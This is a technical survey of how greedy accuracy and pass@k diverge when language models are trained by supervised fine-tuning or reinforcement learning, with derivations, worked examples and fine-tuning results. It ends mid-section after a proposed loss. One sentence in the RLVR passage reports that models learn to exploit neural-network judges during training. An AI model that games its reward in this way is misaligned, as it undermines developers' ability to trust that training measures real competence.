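# Greedy Accuracy and Pass@k Coverage in Language Model Reasoning: When Diversity Helps Search and When It Costs Precision

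## What greedy accuracy and pass@k measure

Greedy accuracy and pass@k are two scores for a language model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems the model solves with a single output, produced by always choosing the most probable next word or word-piece. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k randomly sampled outputs is correct, averaged over the problems. A change in training or in settings can raise one score and lower the other, so pass@k is not just a more lenient version of greedy accuracy.

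### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. This loop never deletes an earlier token. OpenAI, summarising its 2021 work on school mathematics, noted that a solution that veers off course quickly becomes unrecoverable. Later reasoning models often write "wait" and redo a step, but the faulty step stays in the text they continue from.

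The rule for picking the token is the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same question should give the same output every time. (In practice this can fail. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) fixed the number of questions processed together at 128, because the software gave different outputs for the same input when that number changed.)

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable whole answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B, only one is possible. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with an answer of probability 0.3, although the answer that starts with B has probability 0.4.

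Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Before the draw, a setting called temperature, T, adjusts these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, which is why papers write greedy decoding as "temperature 0". Many experiments also exclude very improbable tokens before drawing.

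### One answer, or any of k

For a given model, temperature and problem, let p be the chance that one sampled output is correct. Pass@1 is the average of p over the problems. Greedy accuracy is the fraction of problems whose greedy output is correct, so each problem scores either 0 or 1. Suppose the answer is one token long, and the model assigns probability 0.40 to the right answer and 0.35 and 0.25 to two wrong ones. The problem scores 1 on greedy accuracy and 0.40 on pass@1. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the greedy score would drop to 0, while pass@1 on that problem would drop only to 0.35.

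Papers report single-answer scores using either greedy decoding or an average over samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) dropped greedy decoding for evaluating its long-reasoning models because it led to more repetition and to scores that varied a lot between checkpoints (saved versions of the model during training). It instead reports pass@1 averaged over 4 to 64 samples per question at temperature 0.6. Many samples are needed for a stable average. *Light-R1* (2025) found that scores for the same model varied by over 3 points between runs with 16 samples or fewer, and by around 1 point with 64. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept greedy decoding for its main results for reproducibility, even though sampling gave higher scores.

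For k independent samples, the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, so on one problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k is computed for each problem first and then averaged over problems, and the order matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which a single sample from the model passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, success is practically certain on the first two and has probability 0.39 on the third, so pass@100 over the three is about 0.80. Putting the average p of 0.36 into the formula would instead give almost exactly 1. Pass@1 for a whole benchmark therefore does not determine pass@100, which also depends on how p varies across problems.

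Researchers also call pass@k coverage when they treat the k outputs as candidates and check whether at least one is correct. Coverage is easy to confuse with diversity, which is how much the outputs differ in answer or method. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that for a given k, pass@k depends only on p. Two models with the same p on every problem therefore have the same pass@k for every k, even if one finds several correct methods and the other repeats a single one.

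Even when coverage is high, one of the k candidates must still be chosen for submission, and two methods are common. Majority voting submits the final answer that occurs most often. Best-of-k submits the candidate that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a proof checker, a set of unit tests or another model acting as judge. Verified success is the probability that the candidate chosen by best-of-k is correct. It equals pass@k when the verifier is perfect and can be much lower when it is not.

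Majority voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, which pass@k does not measure. Suppose two of ten samples give the right answer. Voting picks it if the other eight all differ, but if four of the eight agree, voting picks their answer instead. Coverage is the same in both cases. Voting can raise accuracy a lot when errors are scattered. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, reached a pass@1 of 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 86.7% with majority voting.

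### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p, so pass@k has to come from samples. The obvious method is to draw k outputs per problem and see whether any is correct, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose k of the n samples, and the numerator counts the choices that contain no correct sample. The fraction is therefore the probability that k samples drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With n = 10 samples, c = 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are $\binom{10}{5}=252$ possible choices, of which $\binom{8}{5}=56$ contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 7/9, or about 0.78. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every choice contains a correct one and the estimate is 1.

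The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is exactly $1-(1-p)^k$. This is because k samples chosen at random from n independent samples are themselves independent, and the formula averages over all such choices. Chen and colleagues prove it algebraically. The count c follows a binomial distribution, and the identity $\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k}=\binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{c}$ lets us factor $(1-p)^k$ out of the expected value of the fraction. The remaining terms are the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which sum to 1, so the fraction averages exactly $(1-p)^k$.

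A simpler estimate of pass@k substitutes c/n for p in $1-(1-p)^k$. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is consistently too low, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. In the example, it gives $1-0.8^5$, or 0.67 instead of 0.78. It amounts to drawing the five samples with replacement, so the same wrong sample can be drawn twice. A lab that used this estimate could raise its reported pass@k just by drawing more samples.

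### Two ways of training

Most experiments on these scores compare a model before and after one of two kinds of training. The base model is the model before the training stage being studied.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given solutions. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of a reference solution more probable given the question and the preceding tokens. One pass through all the solutions is an epoch. The data usually contain only one or a few worked solutions per problem. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that this pushes the model to concentrate its probability on those few, even when other valid solutions exist.

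In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples an answer, an automatic check decides whether it is correct, and training makes rewarded answers more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open language models, which replaced the learned model of human preferences used in earlier reinforcement learning with a verification function. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI compared final answers in mathematics and ran test cases on code, and it added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning in the required format. It avoided neural networks as judges because models learn to exploit them in large training runs. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on a problem is p, the probability that a single attempt is correct. Plain RLVR therefore optimizes pass@1 at the training temperature and gives no separate credit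 for having at least one success among k attempts.

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper variant of an older method, PPO. PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. For a group with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the score of attempt i, called its advantage, is

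$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The size of each update is limited, and there is usually a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16 attempts. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets about 3.9, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) addresses this limitation.

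### Codex and GSM8K, 2021

Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to evaluate programs translated from pseudocode. A July 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues made it a standard measure. The paper introduced Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k for k up to 100. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 70.2% according to the abstract and 72.3% according to the results table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

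Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature rises with k. For the same 679-million-parameter model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute this to the more diverse samples that higher temperatures produce. Pass@k depends only on whether at least one sample is correct, so additional incorrect samples don't lower the score.

The paper also contains an early case of unclear labeling. It gives a headline single-sample score of 37.7% for Codex-S, a version with further supervised fine-tuning on standalone functions, but a later table lists the model's pass@1 as 32.2% at temperature 0.8. This 5.5-point difference is larger than many of the improvements that papers report. The higher score is most likely greedy accuracy, since Chen and colleagues write that they computed pass@1 for Codex-S at temperature 0, although the caption of the chart showing that score gives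 a temperature of 0.8 for all samples.

SFT can improve pass@1 without reducing coverage. Across model sizes, Codex-S, a fine-tuned version of Codex, beat the corresponding Codex model by an average of 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100. The 12-billion-parameter version solved 77.5% of HumanEval within 100 samples. Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S performed best at slightly higher sampling temperatures than Codex, and guessed that it had learned a narrower distribution.

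The trade-off appeared three months later, in October 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the training problems for 100 epochs and tracked its greedy accuracy (success with one guess at temperature 0) and pass@100 (success within 100 guesses at temperature 0.7) on the test problems. Greedy accuracy rose almost throughout, while pass@100 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They attributed the fall to overconfidence: a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions assigns too much probability to its most likely continuations, which hurts results only when many samples are drawn. Nguyen and colleagues use the current name, "coverage shrinkage", for the wider pattern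 in which pass@1 improves while pass@k gets worse.

This result covers one model on one dataset, and the paper plots the two curves without printing their values. The sampling temperature also stayed at 0.7. An overconfident model might have recovered some of its lost coverage at a higher setting, so the chart doesn't show whether the model could no longer produce the missing solutions or produced them only rarely. A correct final number also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and 100 guesses give more chances to be right by luck than one does. GSM8K has since become much easier for models. Cobbe and colleagues cite 20.6% for a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Rath and colleagues trained reach a pass@1 of 57% to 63% and a pass@32 of about 97%.

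Because of this finding, Cobbe and colleagues stopped training early. They wanted a model to generate 100 candidates per problem, from which a trained verifier would choose one, so they fine-tuned the generator for only 2 epochs, even though longer training would have improved its greedy accuracy. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. A user without a verifier would have been better off with a generator trained for longer.

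## Why one score can rise while the other falls

In Cobbe and colleagues' chart, greedy accuracy climbs while pass@100 falls. On any single problem, a model that is more likely to succeed in one try is also more likely to succeed at least once in a hundred. Pass@1 and pass@k can therefore move in opposite directions only when averaged over problems. Greedy accuracy can also move differently from both, for a separate reason.

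### On one problem the two scores move together

For a fixed k, the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ has slope $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ in p, which is positive whenever p is below 1. Raising p therefore raises pass@k for every k. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, state this as a lemma about any two numbers of attempts. Write $C_j$ and $C_k$ for pass@j and pass@k on the same problem. Solving the first for p and substituting it into the second gives

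$$C_k = 1-(1-C_j)^{k/j},$$

which increases with $C_j$. One score fixes all the others: a problem with a pass@1 of 0.30 has a pass@16 of 0.997, whatever the model.

So if training raises p on some problems and lowers it on none, the benchmark's pass@k cannot fall at any k. A real drop in pass@k (as opposed to sampling noise) means p fell on at least one problem.

### With several problems they can separate

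Suppose model A solves half the problems of a benchmark with p = 0.9 and the other half with p = 0.01, while model B solves every problem with p = 0.3.

| Samples k | Model A, pass@k | Model B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.760 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.817 | 1.000 |

Model A scores much higher with one sample, but Model B is slightly ahead at two and stays ahead for every larger k. If B were a base model and A the result of training it, the training would have raised pass@1 by about half and cut pass@16 by 42 points.

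The two scores can move in opposite directions because pass@k increases much more when a model begins to succeed on a problem than when it improves further. At k = 16, raising a problem's single-sample success rate p from 0.3 to 0.9 adds only 0.003 to its score, because sixteen samples at p = 0.3 almost always include a success. Lowering p from 0.3 to 0.01 reduces the score by 0.848. At k = 1, the same two changes count as +0.6 and −0.29, so together they raise the total at k = 1 but lower it at k = 16.

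The function $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave in p for k above 1. For a given average p, pass@k is therefore highest when every problem has the same p, and lowest when every p is 0 or 1. A model with a pass@1 of 0.455 could have a pass@16 anywhere from 0.455 to 0.9999. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two extremes with a model that has p = 0.5 on every problem and one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but as k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for the first model and stays at 0.5 for the second.

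Chen, Raventós and colleagues compare a similar pair of models on two problems. One always answers the first problem correctly and the second incorrectly, so its pass@k is 50% at every k. The other has only a 0.1 probability of answering each problem correctly, so its pass@k starts at 10%, but it overtakes the first model at k = 7.

### When one model leads at every k

Comparing averages at a few values of k can hide how the successes are distributed. Dragoi and colleagues propose plotting the share of problems on which p is at least τ, for each threshold τ between 0 and 1. Call this share G(τ). They prove that

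$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

For a single problem, $1-(1-p)^k$ is the integral of its own slope, $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, from 0 to $p$. Averaging over problems gives an integral from 0 to 1 in which the slope is multiplied by $G(\tau)$, the share of problems with $p > \tau$. Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of $G$, with weights that are equal at $k = 1$ and concentrate near $\tau = 0$ as $k$ grows.

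In the running example, model B has a larger share of problems above thresholds between 0.01 and 0.3, and model A has a larger share between 0.3 and 0.9. The gap is half of the problems in both intervals. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight, so A scores higher because its interval is wider. At k = 16, B scores higher because its interval has 85% of the total weight, while A's has 0.3%.

If a model's share of problems solved is at least as large as another's at every reliability threshold, its pass@k must be at least as high for every k, but the reverse does not hold. The model with p = 0.5 on every problem matches or beats the all-or-nothing model at every k, yet the all-or-nothing model solves more problems at any reliability above one half. This difference matters to a user who needs the same problem solved dependably, and it is not obvious from the pass@k curve alone.

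For very large k, only the problems with p close to 0 matter. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts an earlier theorem on this. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$, with C and b positive, then the fraction still unsolved after k samples shrinks like

$$C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for given b. Take success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that b = 1 and C = 1. About 1 problem in 100 remains unsolved after 100 samples, and doubling k halves the remainder. With b = 1/2 there are many more near-impossible problems, and halving the remainder takes four times as many samples. If the density instead vanishes fast enough near zero, the unsolved fraction shrinks faster than any power of k. Problems with p exactly 0 never get solved, and the curve then levels off below 1.

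The theorem concerns a limit, but in practice k is finite. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) identifies the problems that matter at finite k. It defines a "boundary" problem as one with p below 0.10 but pass@256 above 0.4, which puts p between about 0.002 and 0.10. Such a problem contributes little to pass@1, so a model can lose the ability to solve it during training with hardly any effect on that score.

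### How success rates split

Zhou models the loss of coverage with two families of solutions to a problem, a correct one with total probability $w$ and an incorrect one with probability $1-w$. Suppose training moves all the probability to the correct family if $w$ reaches some threshold, and to the incorrect family otherwise. Pass@k then rises by $(1-w)^k$, to 1, on problems that reach the threshold, and falls by $1-(1-w)^k$, to 0, on the rest.

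For example, if w is 0.4 on one problem and 0.05 on another, with the threshold between them, the average pass@1 is 0.225 and the average pass@64 is 0.98 before commitment. After commitment, both averages are 0.5.

Zhou attributes training's commitment to the wrong family, even though only correct answers are rewarded, to having too few samples. In a group of 8 attempts at a problem with p = 0.05, there is a 66% chance that none is correct, and at p = 0.01 the chance is 92%. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from such a group. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the shared parameters, and the rare correct solution can become rarer still before training ever rewards it. With exact expected rewards and a penalty for drifting from the base model, the best policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem, so p would rise wherever it was above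 0. The proposition describes what follows if GRPO commits in this all-or-nothing way, but Zhou does not claim that it must.

Overtraining can push success rates to the extremes without any reinforcement learning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a linear classifier that sorts points in 1,000 dimensions into two classes. Once the classifier separates its training points, further training mostly scales up its weights, which pushes every predicted probability towards 0 or 1. On 400 test points, the success probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and pass@1 kept improving while pass@k fell. Because this classifier does no reasoning, the pattern alone does not show that a model has forgotten how to solve anything.

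*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea of polarized success probabilities to explain why some models trained by reinforcement learning have higher pass@k than their base models at small k but lower pass@k at large k. Polarization is not inevitable, however, and training can raise both scores if it improves skills that many hard problems share. Wang, Li and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The trained models had higher pass@k than their base models across the range of k. If the steps succeed independently, the success probability of a chain is the product of the step probabilities, so raising each step from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the success probability of a five-step problem from 0.0024 to 0.168, and its pass@16 from about 0.04 to 0.95.

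### The bias-variance bound

Dang and colleagues try to capture the effect of uneven success rates in one formula. Let e = 1 − p be the error rate on a problem. Average pass@k is then $1-\mathbb{E}[e^k]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over problems.

First write $e^k$ as $(e^2)^{k/2}$. For k of at least 2, raising a number to the power k/2 is a convex operation, and Jensen's inequality then gives

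$$\mathbb{E}[e^k]\;\ge\;\left(\mathbb{E}[e^2]\right)^{k/2}.$$

Next, the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Since e and p have the same variance,

$$\text{pass@}k\;\le\;1-\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-p]\big)^2+\text{Var}(p)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

Dang and colleagues call the average error the bias. Lower bias raises the upper limit on pass@k, and higher variance across problems lowers it. This variance depends on the benchmark and the model, not on noise from drawing a limited number of samples. In their account, supervised fine-tuning reduces the bias but increases the variance, and at larger k the increase in variance can outweigh the reduction in bias.

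At k = 2 the bound is exact. For model A, the average error is 0.545 and the variance is 0.198, which gives a pass@2 of 0.505, as in the table. At k = 1 the inequality in the first step reverses, so the formula is not an upper bound.

The upper bound can be very loose for larger k. At k = 16, it is 0.996 for model A and 0.997 for model B, but the true values are 0.574 and 0.997. In this example, the bound therefore accounts for almost none of the 42-point gap between the models.

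A falling upper bound on pass@k also does not prove that pass@k itself falls. Suppose a model has p = 0.68 on 25 of every 34 problems and p = 0 on the other 9. Its average p is 0.5 and its variance is 0.09. A second model, with p = 0.1 on half the problems and 0.9 on the other half, has the same average but a larger variance of 0.16. Its pass@16 is higher, at 0.91 against 0.74, because it has no problems with p = 0. The mean and variance of p fully determine pass@1 and pass@2, but for larger k, the shape of the distribution near p = 0 also matters, and variance alone does not describe it. Dang and colleagues' histograms of error rates, which develop peaks at both ends during fine-tuning, are better evidence.

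### Greedy accuracy follows the ranking of answers

Everything so far concerns sampled outputs. Greedy accuracy depends on which output comes first, and p alone does not determine that.

An idealized decoder always submits the model's most probable final answer. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 on every problem. If every wrong answer has a probability below 0.3 (for instance 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20), this decoder solves the entire benchmark. If one wrong answer has 0.4 on every problem, it solves nothing. Pass@1 is 0.30 in both cases, and pass@k is the same for every k. Model A is less sensitive to how probability is divided among the wrong answers. The decoder solves the half of the problems where Model A is strong. On the weak half, the right answer would be the most probable only if the other 99% of the probability were spread over at least a hundred answers.

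Greedy accuracy can fall even when pass@1 and pass@k both rise. For example, training might raise B's probability of giving the right answer from 0.30 to 0.35 on every problem, while the probabilities of its wrong answers change from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.25. Pass@k would then rise at every k, but the most probable answer, which was right on every problem before training, would now be wrong on every problem.

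Majority voting has the same dependence, because with many samples it settles on the most probable answer. The proof in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) takes an answer's probability to be the total probability of all reasoning paths that end in it. If the top answer leads the runner-up by δ in probability, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that n votes miss the top answer is at most the number of possible answers times $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With four answers and a lead of 0.05, the bound guarantees 95% reliability only after about 3,500 samples, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

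*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) proves that voting can have opposite results at the same single-sample accuracy p. With three possible answers and p between 1/3 and 1/2, voting accuracy tends to 0 as the number of votes grows if all the errors fall on one wrong answer, and to 1 if they divide equally between two. The gap is still small with three votes. At p = 0.4, they are right with probability 0.352 in the first case and 0.424 in the second.

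In practice, greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and never compares whole answers, so it can miss the most probable text, as the two-token example in the previous section showed. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, classifies it as an approximation to finding the most probable sequence.

Even a perfect search for the most probable text may not return the most probable answer. Suppose forty different solutions lead to the right answer, each with probability 0.01, and a single text with probability 0.05 leads to a wrong one. The right answer has a total probability of 0.40, but the most probable text is wrong. Longer reasoning allows more ways to write each solution, so there is less reason to expect the most probable text to give the most probable answer.

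### How confident should the model be?

Chen, Raventós and colleagues also ask what the ideal distribution of probability over answers would be for someone who can afford k attempts. Rank the model's answers to each problem by probability. Let $c_i$ be the probability (the "confidence") that the model gives to its i-th ranked answer, and let $a_i$ be the share of problems on which that answer is actually correct. With one correct answer per problem and the same confidence profile on every problem, the expected coverage is

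$$1-\sum_i a_i(1-c_i)^k.$$

The i-th term counts the problems whose correct answer has rank i and does not appear in any of the k samples. We want the confidences, adding up to 1, that make this as large as possible.

Suppose a model chooses between two candidate answers, the first right on 60% of problems and the second on the other 40%. With one attempt, it should put all its probability on the first answer. The best probability for the first answer falls to 0.60 with two attempts, 0.525 with five, and 0.507 with sixteen. Using 0.525 gives a pass@5 of 0.97, compared with 0.60 when all the probability is on the first answer, but it lowers pass@1 from 0.60 to 0.505.

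For more than two answers, Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove bounds on the best top confidence $c_1^*$. The first lemma gives an upper bound. Suppose the correct answer is among the top m with probability at least 1 − ε. Their formula, rearranged, is

$$c_1^*\le 1-\frac{(m-1)\,s}{m-1+s},\qquad s=\left(\frac{1-a_1-\varepsilon}{(m-1)\,a_1}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

If the correct answer often ranks below first, a model that gets many attempts should not put too much probability on its top-ranked answer. As k grows, s approaches 1 and the bound falls towards 1/m, the confidence of a model that gives all m candidates equal probability.

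The second lemma gives a lower bound, using only the accuracies of the first two answers, with $a_1>a_2$:

$$c_1^*\ge 1-\frac{(1-a_1+a_2)\,r}{1-a_1+a_2+a_2 r},\qquad r=\left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

When k is close to 1, r is close to 0 and the bound is close to 1, so someone with few attempts should put almost all the probability on the answer most likely to be correct. This bound also falls as k grows.

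Over a wide enough range of attempts, the optimum must fall because both of its bounds fall, though the bounds alone do not prove that it falls at every step. Suppose the top answer is right on half the problems and the second on a quarter, and take m = 2. The best top confidence then lies between 0.57 and 0.67 for two attempts and between 0.28 and 0.51 for sixteen, so it must be lower for sixteen.

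Both proofs compare the real problem with a simpler one in which all the lower-ranked answers are equally accurate, and use Jensen's inequality to show that those answers should share the remaining probability equally. The proofs assume a weak form of approximate calibration, in which higher-ranked answers are right at least as often as lower-ranked ones. Chen, Raventós and colleagues checked this assumption on a fine-tuned model and found that accuracy fell roughly in order of rank.

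Hedging of this kind lowers pass@1 but need not lower greedy accuracy. In the example with two answers, the first answer keeps more than half the probability for every k, so a decoder that takes the most probable answer is still right on 60% of problems. Conversely, if a model moves all its probability to its most probable answer, pass@1 and pass@k both converge on that answer's accuracy. Pass@1 can therefore rise during training just because more samples match the answer that greedy decoding already gave. This does not fully explain Cobbe and colleagues' chart, because greedy accuracy also rose. Their model's greedy answers must have improved on some problems while it lost rare successes on others.

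### Diversity is not coverage

Even at large k, pass@k is not a measure of diversity, because, as Rath and colleagues point out, it depends only on p.

Suppose two models each solve a problem with probability p = 0.3 per sample. The first uses three valid methods, each with probability 0.1, and the second uses only one. Both have a pass@16 of 0.997, but in sixteen samples the first model finds 2.4 methods on average and the second finds about one. This difference doesn't matter to a user who needs any valid proof, but it does matter to one who wants to compare proofs or collect varied training data.

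Reinforcement learning can turn the first model into the second. Dang and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting with several equally good actions and one bad one. Under GRPO, or an older method called REINFORCE, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the probability of the bad action falls to zero and a single good action eventually takes all the probability. Whichever good action happens to be reinforced first becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it again. The probability of success goes to 1, so coverage improves for every k, even though diversity disappears. They also show that under REINFORCE with this penalty, the good actions keep their original proportions, so training preserves the diversity of correct solutions but cannot increase it.

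Rath and colleagues measured a partial version of this in a real model. They compared GRPO with two variants of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct solutions (here, the shortest one for each problem). They measured diversity as the share of distinct three-word sequences among the correct solutions to a problem. It was 0.436 after GRPO and 0.512 and 0.509 after the two variants, and cutting all solutions to the same length barely changed the gap. But pass@8 was 0.914 for GRPO and 0.910 and 0.908 for the variants, and pass@32 was 0.969 for GRPO and 0.972 and 0.967 for the variants. With only 100 test problems, these differences are too small to draw conclusions from.

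GRPO also had the higher pass@1, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity at equal p. Three-word sequences reflect wording as much as method. Still, a practitioner who looked only at pass@32 would have missed the narrowing.

Diversity raises coverage when it moves probability towards correct answers on problems where the model rarely finds them. Suppose each problem has ten possible answers, and model A makes a uniform random guess one time in five. Its success probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.74 and 0.028. Pass@1 drops from 0.455 to 0.384, and pass@16 rises from 0.574 to 0.683. If the guesses instead range over a thousand possible answers, the outputs are still more varied than model A's original ones, but the guesses are almost never correct. The success probabilities become 0.72 and 0.008, and both scores fall, with pass@16 dropping to 0.562.

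### What these results assume

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ requires the k samples for a problem to be independent and to have the same p, which ordinary repeated sampling ensures. Wang and colleagues computed pass@k curves from each problem's success rate over 128 samples, and the curves matched the measured ones with a mean squared error below 0.0001. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence for any particular theory of training.

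The formula does not hold when attempts depend on one another. If a program copied a single output of model B sixteen times, pass@16 would be 0.3. If the program instead prevented repeated answers, and B's only possible answers had probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, four attempts would include every answer, so coverage would be 1 instead of 0.76. A method that lets the model read its earlier failures could fall anywhere between these extremes. The single-problem lemma does not apply to such methods because the probability of success on the first attempt no longer determines coverage.

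Checking only the final answer counts lucky guesses as successes when measuring p, the probability that a single sample is correct. On a probability task whose test set had only 30 different answers, Dragoi and colleagues found that the base model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 samples. Uniform guessing among 30 answers would already give a pass@100 of 0.97. Coverage on short-answer problems at large k can therefore be weak evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

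Checking also matters when choosing which candidate to submit. Chen, Raventós and colleagues assume a checker that never errs, and give compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as practical examples. A proof checker comes close to this, but a program can pass a limited set of tests and still be wrong. If the checker can err, model B's 0.997 is only an upper bound on verified success.

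## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning

Cobbe and colleagues saw pass@100 fall while greedy accuracy rose, but only in one model on one set of word problems. Other researchers have since seen the same pattern in several models. To find its cause, they changed the loss, the saved weights or the training solutions and kept the rest of the setup fixed.

### Training on answers alone

Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They trained on 12,000 problems and tested on 500. The model had to give the final answer without writing out any steps. This made the problems very hard, but it let the researchers compute the probability of any answer directly.

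| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Pass@1 rose with every epoch, while pass@256 fell. The best time to stop therefore depends on the number of attempts: epoch 4 for one attempt, epoch 2 for 16 and epoch 1 for 256. Pass@256 also fell with a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 68.8% to 44.2% over four epochs, and even pass@16 fell from the start.

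Chen, Raventós and colleagues also tested the smaller model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where pass@4k fell from 80.5% after one epoch to 35.8% with further training. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 4,000 uniformly random guesses include the right one about 98% of the time. The model did worse than that even after one epoch, so the 80.5% does not mean that it could solve four fifths of the problems, and the later drop mostly reflects a narrower range of guesses. MATH answers are more varied, but a model that writes no working must be guessing on many of those problems too. These runs clearly show pass@1 and pass@k diverging, but they are weak evidence that fine-tuning damages the ability to reason.

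### Overconfidence and easy problems

To explain the fall, Chen, Raventós and colleagues computed the probability the model gave its greedy answer on each test problem. This confidence grew with each epoch, and by the end only a small fraction of the model's highly confident answers were correct. When the model is confident and wrong, extra samples mostly repeat the same mistake. The confidence lemmas in the previous section predict that this will hurt pass@k at large k.

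Easy problems contributed most to the damage. MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, with level 1 the easiest. At 11% and 86% of the way through the first epoch, the researchers took training problems that the model had not yet seen and calculated how a small training step on each level would affect pass@256 on the test set. They measured the effect using the average negative logarithm of each problem's pass@256. Problems from every level helped at 11%, but at 86%, level 2 problems no longer helped and level 1 problems made the test result worse.

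The model had not been trained on these problems before, so memorizing repeated examples cannot be the whole explanation. By that point, the model already assigned relatively high probability to the right answers on easy problems. Another training step on those problems probably makes it more confident in general, including on problems where its top answer is wrong.

### A loss function for many attempts

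Standard fine-tuning minimizes $-\log p$, where p is the probability of the reference answer. Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose replacing p with the probability that the reference answer appears at least once in N samples:

$$\ell_N=-\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right).$$

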